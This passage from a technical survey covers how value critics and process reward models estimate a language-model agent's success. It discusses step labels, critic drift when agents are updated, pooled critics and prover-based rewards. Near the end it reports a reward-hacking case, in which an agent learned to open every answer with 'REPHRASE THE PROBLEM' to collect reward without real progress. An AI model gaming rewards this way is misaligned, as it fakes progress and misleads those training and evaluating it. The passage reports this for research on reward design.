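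There are two ways around this. Ding and colleagues label only the questions on which SC is above a threshold, and estimate it from 64 or 128 attempts for their training data. Sun and colleagues use a similar ratio, averaged over two completers, and keep sampling attempts at the bare question until each completer has more than ten successes. At a success rate of 1%, that would take over 1,000 attempts on average. So the questions that a completer almost never solves either drop out of the data or need a very large number of attempts. These are the questions on which a critic would most need to tell a weak agent from a hopeless state.

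The correction also fails when SC is close to 1 and the completer repairs nearly every error, because c is then also close to 1 and a wrong step still gets a label near 1.

To find the best cut-off for their ratio, Sun and colleagues compared it with human labels on 1,000 steps from PRM800K and chose 0.5. People were more likely to have marked a step as correct when its ratio was higher. Some steps they had marked as wrong still led to successes, and a hard label would count all of these as correct.

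After Ding and colleagues' full procedure, the share of noisy data fell from 56.2% to 19.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 51.8% to 29.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The procedure also drops the hard questions and softens the labels just before a detected error, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the division. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the stronger model, had noisier labels afterwards, perhaps because low confidence is easier to filter out than successful repairs.

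The correction does little for an agent in the earlier example of the deleted file. Suppose the original agent completes the whole task 60% of the time and the stronger agent 90%. In state A, where a stored copy exists, the correction changes the original agent's label from 0.02 to 0.02/0.6 = 0.03 and the stronger agent's from 0.7 to 0.7/0.9 = 0.78. The labels disagree almost as much as before.

### Label noise or a different quantity?

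Researchers disagree about whether label changes caused by switching the completer need correcting. Xie and colleagues hold that the correctness of a step is "an intrinsic property of the reasoning trajectory", so a label that changes with the completer must contain noise. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) similarly distinguishes a process reward model, which judges whether the current step is correct, from a value model, which predicts whether the solution will succeed. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that human labels are expensive but do not tie a critic to one policy.

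Other papers treat the success probability as the learning target. *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (2024) defines a step's score as the probability of reaching the right answer after it. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) does much the same, and identifies small samples as the main problem. One success in eight rollouts and four in 32 both give a soft label of 0.125, although the second is much better evidence, so the paper proposes training on the counts themselves.

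The two camps also use the same name for their models, which adds to the confusion. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) explains in a footnote which meaning it uses. As recently as September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) listed human marking, rollouts and automated judges side by side as common ways to get step labels.

Whether a label's dependence on the model that finishes the run counts as noise depends on what the critic is for. If a weak model fails after a correct step, a low label is wrong about the step but right about that model's chances. Much of the evidence for noise comes from tests against human step labels, which a success probability isn't meant to match. Ding and colleagues compared their best critic with one trained with help from a large judge model. Both averaged 70.1% accuracy at picking the best of eight answers, but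 they scored 59.1 and 73.5, respectively, at finding the first error on ProcessBench.

There is also evidence for step correctness from tests that use critics to choose among answers. When Xie and colleagues used critics to choose among eight answers by a 14-billion-parameter model, the critic trained on plain hard labels reached 71.5%, below the 72.7% that the model got with its single most likely answer. Their final critic reached 75.9%. A different model had produced the rollouts, so the first critic may have done badly because it estimated the wrong model's chances. Yang and colleagues used the same model for the rollouts and the answers, and their critic trained on a judge's labels still did better than the one trained on rollouts, with 78.6% against 76.0% when choosing among 64 answers to each of 500 problems. This is modest evidence, because the difference is only 13 problems and the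 judge may have been better at maths than the completer.

There are really three quantities here: V^π, V* and step correctness, which is about whether a step is valid, given what came before.

| Case | Step correct? | V^π | V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound step on a hard problem, weak completer | yes | near 0 | 1 |
| "481 is prime", strong completer | no | high | 1 |
| File deleted, stored copy exists (state A) | no | 0.02 | near 1 |
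| File deleted, no copy (state B) | no | 0 | 0 |

In mathematics V* is nearly always 1, because a perfect solver with enough room to write can withdraw any false claim and start again. Definitions of correctness based on possible success can therefore count false claims as correct. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) counts a step as correct if at least one correct solution contains it, which is close to saying that V* is above 0. If solutions may correct themselves, this definition would count "481 is prime" as correct, because a correct solution could make that claim and later factor 481.

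Over-estimation also stops being a label error when the question is whether a state can still be saved. If a completer repairs a mistake and gets the right answer, the state was recoverable. The filter that Xie and colleagues use to improve step labels would delete this evidence. There is some dispute about how much a rare success should count. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) treats steps with very few successes as if they were mislabeled, because the successes tend to be incidental, for example due to a later correction. That may be sensible for training a judge of steps, but not for finding dead ends.

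Under-estimation is still an error for this purpose, and human step labels do not remove it. A person reading the transcript would mark deleting the file as a mistake in both state A and state B, so a critic trained on perfect step labels would score the two deletions the same. An agent can also reach a dead end without making a mistake, by using too many of its turns on sensible reading and testing.

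## What happens to the critic's target when the agent is updated or replaced?

A critic estimates the success rate of the agent whose runs it learned from, so its target changes whenever the agent does. Even a small update can change the target a lot. The old critic's scores for a new agent can be too low in some states and too high in others. Developers therefore either retrain the critic along with the agent or train one critic on the runs of many agents.

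### From the old agent's success rate to the new one's

Call the old agent's policy π and the new one's π′. Their success rates from a state s obey the performance difference identity:

V^π′(s) − V^π(s) = E_π′[A^π(s_1, a_1) + A^π(s_2, a_2) + … + A^π(s_T, a_T)], with s_1 = s.

E_π′ is an average over runs of the new agent, so the new agent picks each action a_t, and its choices determine which states s_t come up. Each A^π(s_t, a_t) is an advantage for the old agent, meaning how much action a_t would have helped or hurt the old agent. The identity adds up these advantages.

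*Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) attributes the identity to Kakade and Langford (2002) and proves it for tasks with a fixed number of steps. For success probabilities the proof is short. Each state along a run of the new agent has a success rate under the old agent. On average, the change in this rate from one state to the next equals the advantage of the action taken between them. The changes add up to the last value minus the first, because the intermediate values cancel. The last value is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, so its average over many runs is V^π′(s). The first value is V^π(s). The advantages therefore sum, on average, to V^π′(s) − V^π(s).

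State A from the earlier example, where the deleted file has a stored copy, illustrates the identity. Restoring the file raises the old agent's success rate from 0.02 to 0.6, so that action has an advantage of 0.58, and any other action has an advantage of −0.02. The old agent restores the file in one run out of 30, so its average advantage is 0.58/30 − 0.02 × 29/30 = 0, as it must be. With the extra line in its prompt, the agent restores the file in nine runs out of ten. The average advantage is now 0.9 × 0.58 − 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.52, and the new success rate is 0.02 + 0.52 = 0.54.

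The advantages are estimated for the old agent, but they matter only in states that the new agent reaches. The old agent's data may contain little information about those states. *Muesli* (2021), a paper on a reinforcement learning algorithm, gives two reasons why an update that looks good on the old agent's data can still lower performance. The new policy may spend more time in states where it had no training, or the advantages may come from an outdated policy.

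### How far can a small update move the success rate?

One way to measure the size of an update is the total variation distance between the old and new policies in a given state, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. If the distance is 0.01, no action's probability changes by more than one percentage point.

If the distance is at most ε in every state that a run can reach, and a run has at most T steps, the following argument bounds how much the success rate can change.

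1. Start both agents in the same state, and let the environment respond identically to identical actions.
2. At each step, draw the two actions jointly so that they coincide as often as possible. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) uses the fact that two policies within distance ε can be made to coincide with probability at least 1 − ε. This construction is called a coupling.
3. As long as the actions coincide, both agents remain in the same state, and step 2 applies again. They stay together for all T steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^T.
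4. Runs that stay together have the same outcome, so only runs that diverge can make the success rates differ.

The success rates can therefore differ by at most

1 − (1 − ε)^T.

| Distance per step, ε | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.99 | above 0.99 |

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 1 − 0.99^100 = 0.63. Most updates of this size will change the success rate far less, because many differences between two runs don't affect the result. But the bound can be reached, for example in a state with 100 steps left where the only way to succeed is to issue a certain command, which works at any step. If the old agent never issues it and the new agent issues it with 1% probability at each step, the old agent's success rate is 0 and the new agent's is 0.63. A perfect critic of the old agent would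 score this state 0, the same as a dead end, although the two agents choose the same action at almost every step.

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* uses limits of this kind to keep each update small enough that the old policy's advantages remain a good guide to the new one. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) restates its guarantee in terms of the largest distance in any state. These limits are hard to meet for language models if every token counts as a step. PPO removes the incentive to push the ratio of new to old token probabilities outside a set range, which was 0.8 to 1.2 in the PPO baseline of Wang and colleagues. Even if every ratio stayed inside that range, the distance could be 0.1 per token, and the bound would pass 0.99 after 44 tokens. Their models wrote up to 8,192 tokens per answer in training.

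### Better on average, worse in some states

An update that raises the average success rate can still lower it in particular states. Suppose that in a state C the agent has correctly removed an outdated settings file, and the tests pass only if the file stays gone. The line in the prompt about checking version control helps in state A, but in state C it sometimes makes the agent put the old file back. With invented numbers for C:

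| | Old agent | New agent | Error of the old critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A (needed file deleted, copy exists) | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.52 too low |
| State C (outdated file removed) | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 too high |
| Average, if both are equally common | 0.31 | 0.495 | 0.185 too low |

Adding the average error of 0.185 to every score would not fix the critic. A's score would rise to 0.205, which is still far too low, and C's would rise to 0.785, which is further from the truth than before. The order would also still be wrong, because the old critic scores C well above A, while the new agent does better from A than from C.

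### Retraining the critic along with the agent

In reinforcement learning, developers usually keep training the critic on the agent's latest runs because the agent's expected results change as it learns. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with a learned reward model, which developers keep fixed during training so that the agent has a stable objective.

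Wang and colleagues make the same point about the critic in PPO, and they also measured how well it keeps up as the model trains. At five points during the training of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, they sampled eight answers to each of 64 maths problems and estimated the success rate at nine places in every answer, using 128 continuations per place. The PPO critic got the direction of 50.34% of the changes in success rate right at the first point and 45.91% at the last.

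The moving target probably explains only part of this. The critic was already at chance at the first measurement, and critics trained on a fixed policy did hardly better, as described earlier. The set of measured cases also changed. The estimated success rate changed across 67.5% of the stretches between neighbouring places at the first measurement, but only 48.6% at the last. The other stretches have no direction to predict, most likely because nearly all continuations succeeded or nearly all failed at both ends.

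Their own method, TPPO, changes how the critic builds up its estimate. Under a fixed policy, each new token changes the odds of success according to Bayes' rule:

odds after = odds before × Pr(token | run succeeds) / Pr(token | run fails).

Suppose an agent's success rate is 0.6, so its odds of success are 1.5. If 2% of its successful runs and 20% of its failed runs continue with a certain token, that token multiplies the odds by 2%/20% = 0.1. The odds fall to 0.15 and the success rate to 0.13. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so the TPPO critic outputs one number per token, adds them up, and converts the sum into a probability. It learns from the same success and failure labels as an ordinary critic.

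The TPPO critic's target is the current policy's success rate, because the two token frequencies in the formula come from that policy and change when it does. With the policy held fixed, this critic got the direction of changes right 52.7% of the time, against 50.7% for an ordinary critic with the same loss. During training, it led the PPO critic by 3.9 to 6.8 percentage points at the last four measurements. Average accuracy on seven maths tests rose from 34.6% with PPO to 41.6% with TPPO for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 37.5% to 45.9% for the 8-billion one. A better critic can therefore help training a good deal even when its step-by-step judgments are only slightly better than guessing.

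### What retraining does for agents

The critic also remains weak on early decisions after retraining, as Liu and colleagues found for agents. They sampled several actions from the same point in a run, continued the run to the end several times after each action, and checked whether a PPO critic ranked pairs of actions in the same order as the measured results. For the third of points furthest from the end of the task, the critic's rankings were close to chance.

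During training, the critic's ordering of actions improved overall but not steadily, and its prediction error fell at first, then rebounded and fluctuated. A developer who stops training at an arbitrary point could therefore end up with a critic worse than an earlier version, even though the later one learned from more recent runs.

Their method, SCALE, adds a second output to the critic that predicts success directly, and gives this prediction more weight when it has been accurate on the current batch of runs. The weight is the product of two numbers, each limited to the range from 0 to 1:

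weight = (1 − B / [r(1 − r)]) × (1 − Var(S − P) / Var(S)).

Here S is the outcome of a run (1 or 0), P is the predicted success probability, and r is the batch's success rate. B is the Brier score, the average squared difference between S and P. A critic that always predicted r would have a Brier score of r(1 − r) and a weight of 0.

This check catches some of the damage from an update. Suppose r is 0.3, so r(1 − r) is 0.21, and a critic with no overall bias has a Brier score of 0.14. Both factors are then 1 − 0.14/0.21 = 0.33, and the weight is 0.11. Now suppose the critic is out of date and its predictions are all 0.2 too low, but otherwise as good as before. The Brier score rises by 0.2², or 0.04, to 0.18, and the first factor falls to 0.14. The second factor stays at 0.33, because subtracting a constant from every prediction doesn't change the variance. The weight falls to 0.05. For a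 batch split equally between states A and C, both factors would be 0 for the old critic. The check would then ignore its predictions, without showing which states it scored too low and which too high.

Liu and colleagues found that the weighting helps. On two tool-use benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with SCALE averaged 51.75 and 49.12 over four attempts per task, compared with 48.00 and 45.83 without the weighting and 36.25 and 26.68 with plain PPO. The check needs the outcomes of the current agent's runs, which are available in training but not when someone applies a finished critic to a new agent.

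### Measuring the current policy afresh

*VinePPO* (2024) avoids the problem of an outdated critic by replacing the learned critic with Monte Carlo estimates. These come from new continuations that the current policy generates from intermediate points in its answers, which is possible because a language model can restart from any point in its own text. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter maths model, PPO's critic had a systematic bias, while the Monte Carlo estimates did not.

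Fresh rollouts always measure the current agent's success rate, but the estimates are noisy and take a lot of compute. With eight continuations and a true success rate of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.18. The developer also has to sample again after each update. Restarting an agent mid-run depends on replaying the run up to that point, which did not always work for Shen and colleagues.

*FOCUS* (2026) combines the two approaches. It runs a limited number of extra continuations from selected states, such as the points where an agent's software condenses a long transcript, and trains the critic on the improved estimates. Each new estimate treats the critic's previous prediction as a fixed number of observations. In an invented example, the old prediction is 0.02 and counts as four observations. If four of eight new continuations succeed, the estimate is (4 × 0.02 + 4)/12 = 0.34. This is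 below the measured rate of 0.5 because the old prediction still shifts the estimate towards the old agent's success rate.

Old runs can also help estimate a new agent's success rate, provided the critic learns from single steps rather than final outcomes, because what a command does to the files doesn't depend on which agent issued it. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains such a critic, which describes likely futures in words instead of giving a number. For each recorded step, the training target combines what happened with the critic's own prediction for the next state, assuming that the current policy chooses the next action, so training doesn't require new complete runs from that policy.

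Suppose the old records from state A include a few runs in which the agent restored the file, and the critic has learned that the success rate afterwards is 0.6. If the new agent restores the file in nine runs out of ten, the critic can compute 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 without any new runs from state A. But if the old agent never restored the file, the records don't show what would have happened, and the critic's estimate is a guess. The method also passes on errors, because each estimate relies on the critic's prediction for the next state.

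### One critic for the runs of many agents

Another option is to train a critic on runs from many agents and hope that it will work for the next one. What such a pooled critic estimates follows from the same argument as for a single agent. The best score for a state is the fraction of training runs through it that succeeded. If the runs come from several policies π_j, this fraction is

f(s) = Σ_j n_j(s) V^π_j(s) / Σ_j n_j(s),

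where n_j(s) is the number of runs by policy π_j that pass through s. The result is an average of the policies' success rates, weighted by how often each policy reaches the state in the training data.

Suppose the original agent reaches state A in 20% of its runs and has a success rate of 0.02 from there. The stronger agent has a success rate of 0.7 from A, but it is more careful and reaches A in only 2% of its runs.

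| Runs in the training data | Original agent in A | Stronger agent in A | Expected successes | Pooled score for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 from each | 200 | 20 | 4 + 14 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 original, 10,000 stronger | 200 | 200 | 4 + 140 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 original, 1,000 stronger | 2,000 | 20 | 40 + 14 | 0.03 |

None of these scores is right for either agent, and the score can change by a factor of more than ten when only the mix of runs changes. With equal numbers of runs, the score is close to the weaker agent's rate because the weaker agent gets into this state more often. The same will often be true of other bad states, so a pooled critic is likely to underestimate how well a strong agent can recover from them. Pooling does help a little in telling dead ends from states that can still be saved. In state B, where no copy exists, every agent's rate is 0 and so is the pooled score, and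 the gap between A and B grows from 0.02 with the original agent alone to 0.08 with equal numbers of runs from both.

A pooled critic can do better if the transcript shows which agent is at work, which is possible because the state includes the agent's own text and agents write differently. If only the stronger agent could have written a passage, that agent gets all the weight in the formula, and the best score is 0.7. But a new agent may write like the weak one and act like the strong one, or resemble neither. Then there is no good basis for any particular weights.

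### Telling the critic which agent it is judging

The critic in *V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) predicts how likely a model is to solve a question before the model starts to answer. Its input is the question and 256 others, each marked to show whether this model solved it. After an update to the model, the developer replaces the 256 results without changing V0's weights.

A small language model turns each question into a list of numbers, and an adapter reduces these to a set of features, like the columns of a table. TabPFN, a network built to predict from small tables, then compares the new question with the 256 old questions and outputs a probability. The developers train only the adapter.

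The training data came from three models with 1.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues trained each on maths problems with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares a group of attempts at the same question instead of using a critic. They saved a copy of each model after every 1,024 samples, which gave about 247 copies per model, and estimated each copy's success rate on a question from ten attempts.

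The critic could reduce its error without reading the questions. If one copy of a model solves 80% of them and another 20%, the critic can predict 0.8 for every question with the first copy and 0.2 with the second. Training therefore included a ranking loss, which compares two questions for the same copy and penalises the critic for scoring one that the copy solved below one that it failed. Adding the same amount to all of a copy's scores doesn't change this loss, so predicting the copy's average success rate doesn't reduce it. Training also kept the ordinary cross-entropy loss so that the probabilities stayed realistic.

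The table compares V0 with an ordinary critic that keeps training as the model changes. AUC is the probability that the critic gives a higher score to a question the model usually solves than to one it usually fails, so 0.5 is chance. The next column shows how often the critic correctly identified which of two copies does better on the same question.

| Model and critic | AUC across questions | Better of two copies | Squared error |
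|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, ordinary critic | 0.840 | 0.675 | 0.113 |
| 1.5B, V0 | 0.913 | 0.940 | 0.072 |
| 4B, ordinary critic | 0.898 | 0.600 | 0.098 |
| 4B, V0 | 0.904 | 0.884 | 0.098 |
| 7B, ordinary critic | 0.830 | 0.547 | 0.140 |
| 7B, V0 | 0.879 | 0.956 | 0.099 |

Some of these test questions had appeared in the critics' training. In a stricter test with entirely new questions, V0's AUC fell to between 0.69 and 0.71, and its squared error rose to between 0.138 and 0.165. The ordinary critic did much worse, with an AUC between 0.51 and 0.56 and an error between 0.267 and 0.583. Always predicting 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.25, which is lower than the ordinary critic's error on new questions.

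V0 is good evidence that a critic can adapt to a new agent without retraining, but it covers only the start of a task. Zhang and colleagues leave predictions during a run for future work. The 256 results mainly reflect how strong the agent is and on what kind of question. For the deleted file, the critic would need evidence of whether this agent checks version control when a file is missing. V0 would give two agents with the same 256 results the same score, even if only one of them had that habit. Probes, which predict a model's failures from its internal activations, can pick up more detail but have to be trained for each model.

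### Using past agents' runs to choose among a new agent's attempts

In *Orchard*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a small value model on runs from their earlier reinforcement learning experiments on software repair. They then used it to choose among several attempts by the agent at each problem. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, their 35-billion-parameter agent solved 69.7% after reinforcement learning and 73.0% when the value model chose the attempt.

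The 3.3-point gain (16 or 17 problems) shows that runs from earlier agents can help to choose among a later agent's attempts, though the later agent was probably closely related to them. A value model can also pick well without realistic probabilities, because it only needs to score a successful attempt above the failed ones for the same problem. Halving the scores of all attempts at a problem would not change its choice.

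*MASPRM* (Yazdani, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues, 2025) trains a critic for teams of language models that pass messages to each other. A tree search tries many possible messages and returns to the ones that led to correct answers. The critic then learns to rank alternative messages from the same point by how often they led to success. With teams of 1.5-billion-parameter models and a 7-billion-parameter critic, the search solved 82.9% of a set of grade-school maths problems, 14.5 points more than with a critic of the same size that judges only finished answers.

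*MASPRM* also asks whether a critic trained with one team can help another team solve more problems with the same compute, without retraining. A gain would show that the critic's ranking carries over to some extent, but it would be little evidence that its scores are accurate probabilities of success for the new team. Even for the original team, the scores may not be such probabilities, because the loss compares only messages from the same point. Adding 0.3 to the scores of all alternatives at one point wouldn't change the loss, so a low score need not mean a low chance of success.

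Using a critic to choose an agent's steps also changes the policy. While collecting the training data, the search could check answers against the correct ones. Later it has to rely on the critic's scores, so it visits different messages even with the same models. By the performance difference identity, choosing steps with positive advantages raises the success rate above the one that the critic learned. In the Game of 24 experiment by Yu and colleagues, the critic's guidance raised the model's success rate about sevenfold, so the unaided rate would be a very poor forecast of the guided one.

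### When the ranking survives but the probabilities do not

Some uses of a critic depend only on how it ranks states. The choice between two next steps is the same whether their scores are 0.1 and 0.3 or 0.5 and 0.7. This is one reason a fixed completer can remain useful after the trained policy has become better than it. Other uses depend on the probabilities themselves. For example, a rule that abandons a run when its score falls below 0.1 would stop too many runs if the agent had improved but the critic hadn't been retrained.

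If an update raises the success rate everywhere without changing how the states rank, a developer can correct the critic's probabilities with only a few hundred runs of the new agent. The developer measures how often the new agent succeeds from states with a given old score, then replaces that score with the measured rate. If the ranking has changed, as with states A and C, this correction fails, because any rule that preserves the order of the old scores still puts C above A.

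A critic can also rank states well for each agent but fail to capture how the agents differ. For the 4-billion-parameter model in the table, the ordinary critic ranked questions almost as well as V0 and had the same squared error, but it picked the better of two copies only 60% of the time, against 88% for V0. A good ranking of questions for one agent therefore doesn't show whether switching to a newer agent would help.

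Even a correct ranking may not help find dead ends. A perfect critic of the original agent ranks state A above state B, which is also the right order for the stronger agent. But replacing old scores with new success rates would work only if the critic could reliably tell 0.02 from 0. Liu and colleagues prove that their success signal is guaranteed to preserve the expected order of two actions only if their true success rates differ by more than twice the critic's largest possible error. For a gap of 0.02, the error would have to stay below 0.01. The best squared error in the V0 table, 0.072, corresponds to a typical error of about 0.27, part of which is noise from estimating each success rate with only ten attempts.

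## Should the target refer to the agent's own policy?

The developer chooses which policy a critic's target refers to, and it need not be the agent's own. An early example is the Go program AlphaGo. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) explain in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* that they would ideally have used each position's result under perfect play. Nobody could compute that result, because it would mean searching about 250 possible moves per turn over about 150 turns, so they estimated the value of their strongest policy instead.

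"Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search" first trained a network to predict human experts' moves, then improved it by reinforcement learning on games against earlier versions of itself. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the original. It then played about 30 million games against itself, and a critic, called the value network, was trained to predict the winner from one position in each game.

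AlphaGo's developers took only one position per game because neighbouring positions differ by a single stone but share the same label. When they trained on complete human games, the value network memorised the results, with a squared error of 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. With one position per game, the errors were 0.226 on the training games and 0.234 on new ones. Critics for language-model agents can memorise results in the same way when developers copy one score onto every step of a run.

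AlphaGo used its strongest policy to train the value network and a network that imitated humans to propose moves for the search, because each worked better than the other in that role. Silver and colleagues suspect that the imitation network was better at proposing moves because humans consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning optimises for the single best one.

In a two-player game, the strongest policy's value can be too high as a substitute for V* because both sides make mistakes in self-play. A position that is lost under perfect play might still be won half the time. An agent working alone has no opponent whose mistakes could help it, so its success rate can underestimate V* but never overestimate it.

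### Rewarding progress under a different policy

In 2024, Setlur and colleagues proposed choosing the policy whose values best help the agent to learn, even if that policy is weaker than the agent. They call it the prover, written μ here, while π is the agent's own policy. The reward for taking step a in state s is

Q^π(s, a) + α A^μ(s, a).

The first term is the agent's own success rate after the step, which ordinary training on final outcomes already rewards. The second is the step's advantage for the prover, weighted by α.

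A separate prover is necessary because the agent's own advantage would add nothing. Policy gradient training raises or lowers the probability of each step according to its reward. Suppose the agent is equally likely to take either of two steps, after which its success rates are 0.3 and 0.1. Its value before the step is 0.2, so the advantages are +0.1 and −0.1. Using the agent as its own prover with α = 1 increases the difference between the two rewards from 0.2 to 0.4. This doubles the size of the update without changing its direction, which is the same as doubling the learning rate.

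The same holds for any number of steps. The advantage A^π(s, a) differs from Q^π(s, a) only by V^π(s), which is the same for every step available in s. Adding a constant to all the rewards in a state doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities of the steps must sum to 1, so only the factor 1 + α remains. Better estimates of the agent's own advantages, such as those in *VinePPO*, can still help by making each update less noisy.

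### Provers that are too weak or too strong

Like a completer, a prover that fails from nearly every state or succeeds from nearly every state has advantages near 0, because its success rate barely changes from one step to the next. In an example from Setlur and colleagues, a strong prover finishes the problem correctly after both a right step and a wrong one, so both steps score 0.

The best-of-K policies show how this happens. If the agent succeeds with probability q after a step, best-of-K succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. The table shows the difference between the prover's values after a good step and after a bad one for three invented agents.

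| Agent's success rate after a good / bad step | K = 1 | K = 4 | K = 32 | K = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 / 0.0002 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 0.10 / 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| 0.60 / 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.21 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

For the agent in the bottom row, 32 attempts remove almost all the signal. The agent in the middle row gets its clearest signal at 32 attempts, and the agent in the top row needs more than 128. A long task can contain states of all three kinds, so no single K suits every state.

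When q is small, 1 − (1 − q)^K is close to Kq, so the prover's advantages are about K times the agent's own. In hard states, a best-of-K prover therefore makes the update much larger but barely changes its direction. It adds little in easy states, so it concentrates training on states where the agent is weak.

### Which provers help

Setlur and colleagues prove a theorem about which provers improve the agent, assuming exact advantages and a small update that multiplies each step's probability by an exponential function of its reward. Under these assumptions, a good prover's advantages differ clearly between the steps that the agent might take, and they don't rank those steps too differently from the agent's own advantages.

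A sign seems to flip partway through the printed proof, so a direct calculation is a safer guide to the size of the effect. By the performance difference identity from the previous section, a small update changes the agent's success rate roughly in proportion to the average of

A^π × (A^π + α A^μ)

over the agent's own choice of steps. For the example with two equally likely steps, advantages of +0.1 and −0.1, and α = 1, this gives:

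| Prover's advantages for the two steps | Average |
|---|---|
| No prover | 0.01 |
| +0.1 and −0.1 (the agent itself) | 0.02 |
| +0.3 and −0.3 | 0.04 |
| −0.3 and +0.3 | −0.02 |

The third prover distinguishes the steps three times as strongly as the agent does and doubles the benefit. The last one distinguishes them just as strongly but rates the wrong step higher, so the update makes the agent worse. A clear signal therefore helps only to the extent that it favors the steps that would help this agent.

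A prover can satisfy both conditions without being stronger than the agent. It may fail more often overall and still have different success rates after two steps from which a stronger agent succeeds about equally often.

### What the 2024 experiments found

Setlur and colleagues began with a toy problem in which a small network had to write a ten-token sequence containing a hidden pattern. Trained on outcomes plus the prover's advantages, the network reached 100% accuracy in 350 iterations, while training on outcomes alone was ineffective. A single number set the prover's strength, and the agent started at 5 on the same scale. Only provers with a strength between 8 and 15 helped. For provers outside this range, the advantages were close to 0 in most states.

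The next experiments used Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters and a set of competition maths problems. In one experiment, a beam search kept a fixed number of partial solutions, sampled three next steps for each, and continued with those that scored best. The score combined the agent's estimated success rate with the advantage under a best-of-4 prover.

This search was 8 to 10% more accurate than sampling complete answers and choosing one with a critic that scores finished solutions. It also needed less compute for the same accuracy, by a factor of 1.5 to 5 according to the abstract, but by a factor of 5 for the largest model and 10 for the other two according to the results section.

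For the 2-billion-parameter agent, best-of-4 was a better prover than best-of-2 or best-of-32 at every search size. When the three models served as provers for one another, the 9-billion model was the best prover for the 2-billion agent, and the 27-billion model was the best for the 9-billion agent. But for the 27-billion agent, the weaker 9-billion model was a better prover than the 27-billion model.

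In reinforcement learning, adding the prover's advantages to outcome rewards improved accuracy by more than 7% and cut the number of samples needed about sixfold. When a run fails, an outcome reward makes all of its steps less likely. The added advantage can still reward a step in that run if the step improved the prover's chances of success, so the agent keeps trying useful beginnings that it cannot yet finish.

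The smallest model was the best prover for both agents that Setlur and colleagues trained this way. Within a few updates, the agents became stronger than their provers, but the fixed critic continued to help. By then, its scores would have been poor forecasts of the agents' success. The researchers expected that updating the prover during training would help further, but could not test this.

### What later work found

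Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested the method on Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. The task was to find a path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to the end of one of its branches. With ten branches of ten nodes each, the model never produced a right answer at the start. Every advantage was therefore 0, both under the model's own policy and under a prover built from it.

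They next used two better provers, based on models that solved about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. About half of the steps now had a non-zero advantage with the first prover, and about 60% with the second. Training still failed, and the agent often ended up repeating characters until it ran out of space. The same method worked on graphs with three branches of three nodes, which the model solved about 20% of the time before training.

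Prakash and Buvanesh believe that the provers were poorly aligned with the agent. The calculation above suggests another reason. If the agent fails from every state, A^π is 0 for every step, so A^π × (A^π + α A^μ) is also 0 whatever the prover's advantages. One small update therefore cannot raise the success rate. A series of updates could help only by eventually bringing the agent to states from which it sometimes succeeds, and the theorem does not guarantee that they will.

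The model learned to solve the hard graphs from outcome rewards alone when half of its training graphs were easier ones with five branches of five nodes. Easier graphs with only two branches, or with branches of only two nodes, did not help, because the model learned shortcuts that fail on the hard graphs.

Prakash and Buvanesh tested one small model on one artificial task, and they wrote their own versions of several methods because no official code was available. Their failure to make the method work is therefore modest evidence against it in general, but it shows that a prover with plenty of non-zero advantages is not always enough.

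Theory is more favourable. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that rewarding each step by its advantage requires much less of the starting model than rewarding outcomes does. The model has to be good at predicting the next token rather than a whole sequence. As of April 2026, the prover method was still a standard baseline. For example, *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) compares a new kind of step reward with both the prover method and plain success rates from rollouts.

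### Why the reward is an advantage and not a success rate

Setlur and colleagues also tried rewarding each step with the prover's success rate after it, Q^μ, instead of the advantage A^μ. The agent learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". A strong prover can solve the problem just as well after this sentence as before it, so the sentence received a high reward even though its advantage would have been about 0.

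Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, 2025) prove that the same problem can affect even a perfect learner with exact values. In their example, an agent chooses between two rooms, b and c, and then takes one of two actions there. In b the actions score 1 and 0, and in c they score 2/3 and 1/2. The best policy goes to b and scores 1. The values come from a policy μ that goes to b but takes the action that scores 0. In c, μ would take the action that scores 1/2.

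| Route | Reward with Q^μ | Reward with A^μ | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, then its better action | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
| c, then its better action | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 | 2/3 |

An agent rewarded with Q^μ prefers c and ends up with 2/3 instead of 1. The reward for entering c already includes the 1/2 that μ would score there, and the reward for the next action includes it again. If the agent is rewarded with the advantage instead, the next action earns only the extra 1/6.

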